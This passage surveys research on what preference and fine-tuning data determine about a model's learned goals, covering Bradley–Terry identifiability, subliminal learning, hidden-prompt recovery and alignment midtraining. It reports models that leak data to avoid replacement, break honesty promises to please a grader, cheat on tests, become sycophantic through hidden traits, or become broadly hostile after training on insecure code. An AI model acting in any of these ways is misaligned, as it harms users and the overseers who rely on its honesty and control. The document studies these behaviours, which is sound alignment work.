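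Comparisons determine all the rewards for a prompt, up to a constant, as long as some chain of comparisons connects every pair of answers. For example, if A beats B 73% of the time, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and if B beats C 88% of the time, B's reward is 2 higher than C's. A's reward is then 3 higher than C's, so A should beat C 95% of the time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, count how many probabilities are left to test the model. Ten answers have 45 pairs, each with a choice probability, but only 9 independent rewards. If annotators compare every pair, 36 probabilities are left for this. Demonstrations can't test the model this way, because any set of frequencies fits some reward.

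Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons links answers to different prompts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes it meaningless to take the median of several reward models' scores, because each model may have added a different constant for the prompt. They solved the problem by penalising any pair of answers whose rewards did not sum to about zero. This sets the constant by convention, since the annotators' comparisons don't determine it.

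Real datasets also mostly lack these chains. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that each combination of prompt and answer is typically unique, so most of the data consists of isolated pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the classical identifiability result to Lester Ford in 1957 and argues that it does not carry over directly, since one network has to score every prompt and answer. The network's tendency to give similar text similar scores connects an isolated pair to the rest of the data. *ResponseRank* therefore concludes that scores are comparable only between items, or features of items, that are connected by similar training comparisons.

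### Annotators who disagree or overlook things

These results assume that everyone has the same reward and makes errors of the same kind. Suppose instead that 70% of annotators value a detailed answer 1 point above a brief one, and the other 30% value it 4 points below. The detailed answer wins 51.7% of comparisons, so its fitted reward is 0.07 higher. Yet the average of the annotators' rewards is 0.5 higher for the brief answer. A population in which everyone was nearly indifferent could produce the same 51.7%.

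If the dataset records who made each choice, a researcher can fit a separate reward for each annotator. Otherwise, the researcher has to recover several rewards from a mixture of the annotators' choices. Fang and colleagues describe such mixtures as notoriously difficult to analyse, and statisticians are still working out when they are identifiable.

Annotators can also agree about what matters and fail to notice it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the log odds of the Bradley–Terry model with

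$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \eta + a\left(R(y) - R(y')\right)$$

Here $R$ is the reward the annotators would apply after full consideration, $a$ measures how well they can detect the difference between the two answers, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as preferring whichever answer comes first. A vote near 50% may mean that the two answers are about equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few annotators spot.

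Xing shows that this can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, there are no default tendencies, and $a$ is 0.1 for A against B, 0.5 for B against C and 0.05 for A against C. A then beats each of the others 52.5% of the time, and B beats C 62% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their overall share of wins. B wins 55% of its comparisons and A wins 52.5%, so the fitted reward puts B first.

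A reward can reproduce the log odds exactly only if they sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. In this example, the sum from A to B to C and back to A is 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5, which is a warning sign. Xing found cycle sums too large to be explained by sampling noise in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers. Limited attention could cause them, but so could a mixture of voters with different tastes.

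Other errors leave no sign in the data. If annotators favor familiar formats by a consistent amount, the log odds still cancel, and the fitted reward includes the bias. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate reward, attention and default tendencies. The formula shows this, since any observed log odds fit any difference in $R$ if $\eta$ is free. Other measurements may help. In a separate dataset of perceptual comparisons, response times carried information that single choices did not about the size of the difference.

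Diversity among labellers can help as well. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) studies several labellers, each of whom relies on some features that matter and perhaps some that do not, such as length. It shows that the features common to all labellers are identifiable if rewards are linear in the features and vary enough between labellers. These common features are the ones that matter, provided that every labeller uses all the features that matter and no irrelevant feature influences everyone. If everyone favours length, the data contain nothing to distinguish it from a feature that matters, and it is then part of the demonstrator's reward whether or not the developers wanted it there.

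### Scored answers

A dataset of scored answers contains the grader's reward, at least for the answers it lists. Recovering that reward requires no behavioural model, and scores are comparable across prompts, so the constant for each prompt is also known. If the grader is noisy, repeated scores of the same answer give that answer's average score.

The dataset gives scores only for the answers it lists. An entry that gives 1 to the answer "42" doesn't show whether the grader would also accept "forty-two". A researcher could find out by running the grading program, but the dataset doesn't include it. The scores also don't determine the implicit reward. If two developers trained the same starting model on the same scored answers, but with different penalties or for different lengths of time, the log ratios of their models would differ.

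### Prompts and answers the data lacks

Unlimited data of a given kind provides unlimited examples of the prompts and answers that occur in it, but Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) show in *Position* that it determines little about anything else. They trained small language models on strings of *a*s followed by an equal number of *b*s, such as *aabb*. They then gave the models prompts that break this pattern, such as *abaa*, and checked whether the completed strings still had equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s.

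Pattern-breaking prompts never occur in the data, so a model's loss on the data doesn't depend on how it completes them. The trained models balanced the letters on these prompts 43.7% of the time on average, with individual runs ranging from 34% to 63%. Reizinger and colleagues also gave two other sets of models extra training on pattern-breaking prompts. The set trained to violate the rule balanced the letters 0% of the time, and the set trained to obey it did so 83% of the time. All three sets had nearly the same loss on ordinary strings, between 0.020 and 0.022.

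The experiment shows that the original data is consistent with either 0% or 83%. It doesn't show that ordinary training could lead to either result, because the extra training used data that the first set of models weren't trained on. Ordinary training did much better than an untrained model, which scored zero. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to *inductive biases*, tendencies of the network and the training method to favour some solutions over others.

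Even if every prompt has some chance of appearing, a model can be very close to an ideal one overall and still fail on some prompts. Reizinger and colleagues consider prompts that contain a series of worked examples followed by a new question. In their setting, the probability of such a prompt falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. They construct a model that matches an ideal one except on these prompts, where it swaps the two most likely answers and so always gets the new question wrong. With enough examples in the prompt, its divergence from the ideal model is arbitrarily small.

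A fine-tuned model's implicit reward on a prompt unlike any in the dataset therefore depends on how training generalised. Knowing all the starting model's probabilities would not be enough to determine that reward either. Two models with different weights can give identical probabilities, and Reizinger and colleagues cite evidence that such models can diverge when fine-tuned on the same data. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) adds that two models with almost the same outputs can represent text internally in very different ways.

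### Reward models that fit the same comparisons

Eisenstein and colleagues measured the effect of missing coverage on reward models. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

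The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons like those in training. At 3 billion parameters, they averaged 69.2% on judgments of helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of the same 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, both for helpfulness and for summaries.

Some of those choices may have been near-ties, but the scores also differed. Reward models with different pretraining gave a model's highest-scoring answers significantly lower scores than reward models that shared its pretraining did. Training a language model on one of the rewards increased the disagreement, because it moved the answers further from those the annotators had compared. Some of the disagreement must be ordinary estimation error, since the datasets were finite. More comparisons of the same kind of answer would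 reduce that error, but would still not cover the unusual answers that optimisation produces.

One response is to combine several reward models, for instance by averaging their scores or subtracting a penalty when they disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles were more reliable than single models, especially when the members were pretrained differently. But sometimes all five members made the same mistake. Language models trained on the combined rewards wrote summaries that were too short when the reward measured factual accuracy and too long when it measured overall quality. An ensemble contains only a few of the rewards that fit the data, and similar training methods tend to find similar ones, so agreement among its members is weak evidence that they are right.

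Later work found larger and more systematic differences. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same comparisons and settings to test whether differences between the two families would persist. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between their rankings of words about achievement and relationships narrowed at first, then stopped closing about a third of the way through training. In runs on another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap, which suggests that much of it came from a shortage of data. However, reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

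A gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although that group's method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, found that reward models slightly favour answers written by the language model they started from, even among reward models trained on the same source of comparisons.

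### Recovering a hidden prompt

A dataset can determine far more when the researcher knows which model wrote it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) prove this in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* for *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of cats, writes answers unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers may then start naming cats as its favourite animal.

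The teacher often gets its trait from a *system prompt*, an instruction placed before the conversation. Let $s^*$ be this hidden prompt, and let $p(y|x,s)$ be the known model's probability of answer $y$ to query $x$ under system prompt $s$. The researcher looks for the prompt that makes the dataset most probable. With unlimited data, the loss to minimise is

$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[H\big(p(\cdot|x,s^*)\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x,s)\big)\right]$$

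The first term is the average randomness of the teacher's answers, which does not depend on $s$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer distributions under the two prompts. It is smallest when $s = s^*$, so the true prompt minimizes the sum.

It is also the only minimum if no two prompts lead to exactly the same probabilities. Hu and colleagues adapt a result from 2025 to show that this condition holds with probability one for a model with random initial weights and finitely many steps of training. An exact match has probability zero, just as it does for two numbers drawn at random from a continuous range.

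This is consistent with the results on coverage, because Reizinger and colleagues allow the model to do anything on prompts outside the data, whereas here the only unknown is the system prompt of a fixed model. Once the researcher has inferred the prompt from the numbers, they can run the model with it and see what the teacher would say about animals. They can also compute the log ratio of the teacher's probabilities to the unprompted model's for any query, which gives a complete implicit reward for the teacher relative to that model. The theorem doesn't extend to human annotators, because they are not a known model with a hidden prompt.

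The proof also assumes exact probabilities, but deleting a comma from the prompt might change them too little to detect in any real dataset. The theorem requires answers sampled from the model's full distribution, while the experiments often used settings that cut off unlikely tokens, and filtered the results for formatting.

Since nobody can search every possible prompt, Hu and colleagues developed SALVE, an approximate method. It first replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and tunes them until the model predicts the dataset well. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes the model put the vectors into words. SALVE builds up the wording one sentence at a time, and in each round it keeps the four candidates that best predict a sample of the data.

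They tested SALVE on 10,000 number sequences for each of four animals, with five runs per animal. It named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The earlier method it builds on succeeded in 7, and seven other prompt-search methods succeeded in none. Given the recovered prompts, the original model chose the right animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the true prompts and 4% with no prompt. The recovered prompts had an average loss of 0.437 on new sequences, compared with 0.410 for the true prompts, so SALVE found the trait but not the best-fitting text.

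Students built on two Llama models barely changed their favourite animal after the standard fine-tuning, yet SALVE could still name the teacher's from the data. Hu and colleagues suspected the training method, so they tried adding 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt and, separately, training only the table that turns tokens into vectors. With either change, the Llama students acquired the preference. The dataset and the starting model were the same throughout, so they did not determine what the student would learn, even though SALVE could identify the teacher's prompt from them.

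The method was less reliable when the researchers gave the teacher its trait by altering its internal activations. There may be no prompt that reproduces such a teacher exactly, so the theorem does not apply. In about a third of these runs, SALVE had a candidate prompt that named the animal but did not select it, in some cases because a more generic prompt fitted the numbers better.

Preference comparisons can also carry hidden traits. Hu and colleagues used an existing technique to select 25,000 of 740,000 real comparisons, keeping those in which a prompt, such as one demanding flattery, made the preferred answer relatively more likely. Training on the selected comparisons made five models more sycophantic, although the comparisons looked unrelated to flattery. For most of the models, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt from which another language model could usually guess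 the trait. It could almost never do so from prompts recovered from randomly chosen comparisons. For a variant of this setting, Hu and colleagues prove that the hidden prompt fits the comparisons at least as well as any other, but not that it fits better than all others.

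## Experiments in which the same fine-tuning data gives different goals

Training data does not always determine how a model behaves on prompts unlike those in the data, as Reizinger and colleagues found with strings of letters. Several groups have studied what else affects this behaviour. They build datasets that fit two goals, train models on them from different starting points, and test the models in situations where the two goals would lead to different behaviour. Their results concern the learned goal, not the demonstrator's reward or the implicit reward.

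### Ambiguous training environments

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal definition of ambiguity for models that learn from rewards. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of conditions that occur in training, $U$ the reward that the developers use, and $\tilde U$ some other reward. The training environment is ambiguous between $U$ and $\tilde U$ if both have the same optimal policies under every condition in $\mathcal{S}$:

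$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\pi}[U] = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\pi}[\tilde U] \quad\text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}$$

In one formal version of goal misgeneralisation, an agent is optimal for a goal $U$ in training, but under new conditions it is optimal for a different goal $\tilde U$ and does very badly on $U$.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if such a $\tilde U$ exists, and the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, then it may return one that misgeneralises. This conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption. Real training methods favour some of these optimal agents over others, so the proof shows that misgeneralisation is possible but not how likely it is.

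*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured the risk with a simulated mouse in a maze. The mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. When the cheese is there, the same route leads to both the cheese and the corner. A maze is *distinguishing* if a mouse that perfectly pursued the corner could do badly at reaching the cheese.

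Even one distinguishing maze makes the environment formally unambiguous, but in practice it may not prevent the mouse from learning to pursue the corner. Suppose the mouse's total reward in each maze is between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the mazes is distinguishing. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 in each distinguishing maze and nothing in the others, so its average score is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training stops once the mouse's average score is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\epsilon$, training can produce a mouse that pursues the corner.

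Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary reinforcement learning on randomly chosen mazes, the mouse kept pursuing the corner until the share reached about 10%. In a second environment, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough for the mouse to pursue the cheese rather than the dish. In a third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and most training mazes had far more chests than keys. In mazes with more keys than chests, the mouse prioritized collecting keys too much unless about 10% of its training mazes had been of this kind. In an earlier experiment with a different game, 2% was enough.

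A smaller share of distinguishing mazes was usually enough when a second program chose the mazes, favouring those where the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible score. When 1% of the mazes were distinguishing, every version of this method taught the first mouse to pursue the cheese. One version could also edit mazes, and it worked even when none of the original mazes were distinguishing, as long as its edits could create some that were. In the environment with keys, however, a version that had to estimate the best possible score did worse than ordinary training.

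All these versions need a reward function that gives the right score in mazes the developers may never have thought about. A fixed set of demonstrations doesn't include one. To create new examples that distinguish between the possible goals, someone would have to know what the demonstrator would have done.

### One set of cheese preferences, two values

If no examples in a fine-tuning dataset distinguish between possible goals, something other than that dataset must determine which goal the model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried to control this with *midtraining*, which is further training on documents after general pretraining and before fine-tuning. The documents discussed a *model spec*, a description of how developers want a model to behave and why.

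The fine-tuning data consisted of conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they value American things, or simply because they like those cheeses. Li and colleagues wrote a spec for each of the first two explanations. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about affordability and another on documents about America, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

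The first model consistently preferred more affordable items in areas that the cheese data did not cover, such as art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. As a control, Li and colleagues gave other models the same documents and general instruction training but no cheese conversations, and these models showed the values less strongly. The researchers ran each condition with four random seeds.

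The control matters because the documents might have produced the values without any help from the cheese data. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined this possibility in six models. For a value measured by $T$, they calculated

$$T(\text{both}) - T(\text{cheese only}) - T(\text{documents only}) + T(\text{neither})$$

If the documents alone raised pro-America answers by 10 points and the cheese data alone by 5, a combined rise of 15 points would give a result of zero. A positive result means the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese data.

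The result was clearly positive in six of 12 cases, marginally positive in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. For Llama, it was 16 points for America and −4 points for affordability, though the −4 could be chance. In three models, the documents about America produced stronger pro-America views without the cheese data than with it. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of the original method and trained each model only once, so these figures are less certain than those from a full replication.

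In either case, the cheese data did not determine the learned value. If the effects of the documents and the cheese conversations add up, the value came from the documents, and the conversations did little to select it. If the effects interact, the documents changed what the model learned from the conversations. A developer who hopes that explaining a rule will make demonstrations of it generalise needs the effects to interact.

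Li and colleagues also tested whether models would take harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Each model played a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and can prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations that demonstrated good values. Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions 68% of the time and Qwen3-32B 54% of the time. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning reduced these rates to 48% and 14%. Training the models on documents explaining the spec before this fine-tuning reduced the rates to 5% and 7%.

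More fine-tuning data could partly replace the documents. Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed. Models that had read the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach a comparable rate. But with 80,000 conversations and written-out reasoning, Qwen3-32B's rate was close to zero whether or not it had read the documents.

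### Charter or profit

Baines and colleagues built a larger test around a fictional shipping business in which a model assigns crews to trading runs. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter. Its rules first exclude crews that lack the necessary skill or have worked too much that week, then rank the rest by factors other than cost, such as how long they have waited for work. Another set described dispatchers who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew, since the payment for each run is fixed.

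The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens from one of the two sets of documents. They trained a control model on unrelated documents. After general instruction training, each model was fine-tuned on the same 8,192 examples of assignments, in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice of crew. In one example, a crew called Kest was the only one with enough skill for the run and also the cheapest, at 405 coins compared with 510 for the next cheapest. The answer gave only the assignment, without a reason.

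The researchers then tested the models on 3,000 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured different crews. They repeated the experiment after replacing 164 (2%) of the fine-tuning examples with ones in which the two conflicted and the answer followed one of them. The table gives the share of decisions that followed the charter, then the share that maximised profit. In the rest, the model chose another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

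| Documents read beforehand | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| Unrelated | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| Profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

When the fine-tuning examples were all ambiguous, the documents had a large effect. Three models with identical fine-tuning data followed the charter in 90%, 37% and 5% of cases. With 164 examples that favoured profit, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it in only 13% of cases, compared with 5% for the control model. Increasing the midtraining to a billion tokens raised this to only 17%.

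The profit-trained model changed less. After 164 examples that favoured the charter, its rate of maximising profit fell from 92% to 46%. It still chose profit slightly more often than the charter, although Baines and colleagues describe the change as a reversal. A smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, did reverse, from 84% profit to 17%. The researchers trained most of these models only once, so the difference between the two models may be partly due to chance.

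The contrary examples also changed how the charter-trained model responded to price. The crew chosen under the charter cost, on average, about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew. After ambiguous training, the model followed the charter about equally often however large the price difference was. When 2% of the training examples favoured profit, it followed the charter much less often as the price difference grew.

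None of this showed up in conversation. Baines and colleagues compared charter-trained models that had seen the 164 examples favouring profit with those that had not. The models knew the charter's rules equally well, recited them equally often when asked how they would choose a crew, and were about equally likely to put rules before profit when answering general questions. An auditor who asked them about their values would have concluded that they had the same goal.

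### Rules without demonstrations

A dataset can also be consistent both with following a whole set of rules and with following only the ones it demonstrates. In another experiment, the documents covered all seven of the charter's rules that can decide which crew gets a run. Every fine-tuning example favoured the charter over profit, but only five of the seven rules ever decided the answer.

The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, whether or not they had been midtrained on documents about the charter. When one of the other two rules decided the answer, GLM-4.5-Air followed it 53% of the time with this midtraining and 19% without it. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain was smaller still when the documents described these two rules without working through any cases. Midtraining therefore made the models more likely to follow the whole charter, but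 they did not do so reliably.

A second setting gave a worse result. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, Python 4, trained models on documents about it, and then fine-tuned them on programs that demonstrated four of its unusual rules, such as ending each line with two semicolons. Fine-tuning raised GLM-4.5-Air's use of the four demonstrated rules from 76% to 91%, but it lowered the model's use of four other rules, which it had learned only from the documents, from 75% to 50%.

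The fine-tuning method also mattered. In tests on a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, the charter-trained model followed the charter in 40% of conflicts after fine-tuning on ambiguous demonstrations, compared with 20% for the control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning on the same kind of ambiguous assignment, the gap was 8 percentage points, and both models favoured profit.

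When the models reasoned in writing, the charter-trained one was moderately more likely than the control to follow the charter before reinforcement learning. This advantage shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. The charter-trained model often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. The data and the starting model were not enough to predict the outcome, as with the students that failed to acquire a teacher's love of cats until the training method changed.

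### Prior training or a few examples

These results are mostly compatible, although some suggest that prior training decides a model's goal and others suggest that a small amount of distinguishing data does. The datasets differ in which goals fit them. "Follow the charter" and "maximise profit" both fit all 8,192 ambiguous examples. After the researchers replaced 164 of them with examples favouring profit, "maximise profit" still fitted every example but "follow the charter" fitted only 98%, so the dataset was no longer ambiguous between the two goals.

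Suppose an ideal observer initially believes that the charter is a million times more likely than profit to be the rule behind the answers. Ambiguous examples don't change these odds. If each contrary example is ten times more likely under profit than under the charter, six of them make the two rules equally likely, and 164 make profit almost certain. A strong prior can therefore determine which rule the observer infers when all the examples are ambiguous, but it has almost no influence once the data includes a few contrary examples.

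Neural networks do not learn in this way, and the number of examples they need varies widely. Baines and colleagues repeated the test of the email agent after replacing some of the good conversations with ones that violated the spec. When 2% of the conversations violated the spec, Qwen2.5-32B behaved harmfully 31% of the time if it had read the documents and 65% if it had not. At 20%, the model that had read the documents returned to its original rate of 67%. Qwen3-32B returned to its original rate only when 80% of the conversations violated the spec.

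The mouse in the first maze environment needed about 10% of its mazes to be distinguishing ones, although it had no midtraining to overcome. One likely reason is that a demonstration gives the right answer directly, whereas a mouse that runs to the corner learns about the cheese only if it happens to find it. The 2% in the shipping experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how much distinguishing data other tasks need.

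The effects of midtraining may also fade during later, mostly unrelated training. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

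On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences largely disappeared in other tests. In conversation, both models trained on the documents did at least as well as the one trained without them, and the model trained on documents about bad behaviour did best on one benchmark. When the models acted as agents, for instance on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

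OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made good and bad behaviour a more prominent subject, whichever behaviour they described. The result is evidence against relying on midtraining alone. It is weaker evidence against Li and colleagues' method, because the documents told stories about AI systems and did not explain the examples that came later. The mathematics and coding tasks also gave the model few opportunities to choose between the goals the documents described.

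Together, the experiments suggest that prior training can determine which goal a model learns when several fit the fine-tuning data equally well. When some examples favour one of those goals, they often override the effect of prior training.

### Starting models and prompts

Models also differ before anyone tries to influence them. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen and Llama on two datasets of preference comparisons, using two training methods. They then asked the models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. They fitted a model from psychology to the answers. In that model, people trade off being informative, being kind, and appearing to be one or the other.

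One dataset made both models more informative, and the other made them kinder. But Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did under every combination of dataset and method, and training on the same data did not make them converge. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the starting model may matter more than the dataset. They made only one pass through each dataset, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. The weights also depend on the psychological model accurately describing how language models choose, so the problem of the unknown planner applies here too.

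Earlier fine-tuning can change what a model learns later. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a dataset in which users propose correct solutions to problems and the model praises the users. This data fits both "praise users who are right" and "praise users". They attached the same system prompt to every example, then tested whether the model would endorse wrong solutions under that prompt and under others.

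Zhao and colleagues trained a model to praise users under a prompt that asked for a playful character. The model's rate of praise was 26 points higher under that prompt than under other prompts. They then repeated this training on a model that they had first trained, on ordinary web text, to respond under the playful prompt as it would with no special prompt. For this model, the difference was 6 points. That earlier training contained no examples of praising users, but it changed how widely praise later spread to other prompts.

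Some of these side effects are predictable. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four starting models on one value at a time and measured how far their behaviour shifted on 66 values. These shifts had a correlation of 0.45 with the similarity between two values in the starting model's activations, but only 0.05 with the similarity between written descriptions of the values. A description of what a dataset teaches is therefore a poor guide to what else a model will learn from it. The patterns of similarity were very similar across all four starting models, which suggests that different models may often generalise in similar ways despite the differences that Murthy and colleagues found.

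The reason a user gives for a request can change what a model learns from the same answer. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning models to write code with security flaws without disclosing them. Some of these models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users' requests said that the insecure code was for a computer security class.

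The two datasets had identical answers but different prompts, and the prompts distinguished the two goals. Secretly giving someone unsafe code fits a general willingness to harm people, while supplying it on request for a class does not.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

It is hard to create a situation where the goals "do what the developers intend" and "do whatever the grader rewards" conflict, because they agree whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. A capable model may also recognise an artificial conflict as a test and choose the answer it thinks the testers want.

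In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) create the disagreement by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe what the grader rewards. The documents do not show any model acting on this information, because the fine-tuned model might then simply imitate that behavior.

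Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader did not work. In early tests, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style of code, concluded that the leadership must want the same, and adopted it. Similarly, a model that learned the grader liked a style might infer that users liked it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader and another party have opposite preferences, and a second copy on documents in which those preferences are swapped.

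Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often the first copy shows feature $f$, having learned that the grader $G$ wants it and the developer $D$ wants the opposite. Let $R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$ be the same rate for the second copy. The measure is the difference in log odds:

$$\Delta_f = \log\frac{R(G_f, D_{\neg f})}{1-R(G_f, D_{\neg f})} - \log\frac{R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)}{1-R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader, and a negative value means it sides with the developer. Any fixed preference for $f$ raises both rates, so its effect largely cancels out. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

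They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but had to break that promise to finish its work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership valued honesty. It did so 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership valued finished tasks. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The difference in log odds was about 4.2 for the late version and 0.7 for the early one.

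The late version also broke its promise in most cases before reading any of the documents, as a model would if it already assumed that the grader rewarded finished tasks. On 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, the average tendency to side with the grader also rose during training. A version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

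In Alice's poker game, her call fitted two opposite goals because nobody knew what she believed about Bob's cards. Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the model's beliefs themselves instead of inferring them from behaviour. The method still depends on the model using what it has read. In some environments, the models seldom recalled the new information, so a small difference there could mean either that the model does not care about the grader or that it did not think of it. Differences between the two sets of documents, other than the preferences they describe, could also favour one party. The results apply only to the kinds of task the researchers tested.

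More training data may not lead a model to the goal developers want. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. If the engineer is always right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" both fit every label. If the engineer makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, only the second goal fits every label. The mouse eventually learned to pursue the cheese because its reward was right even in unusual mazes, but here each new label rewards the engineer's answer, even when it is wrong.
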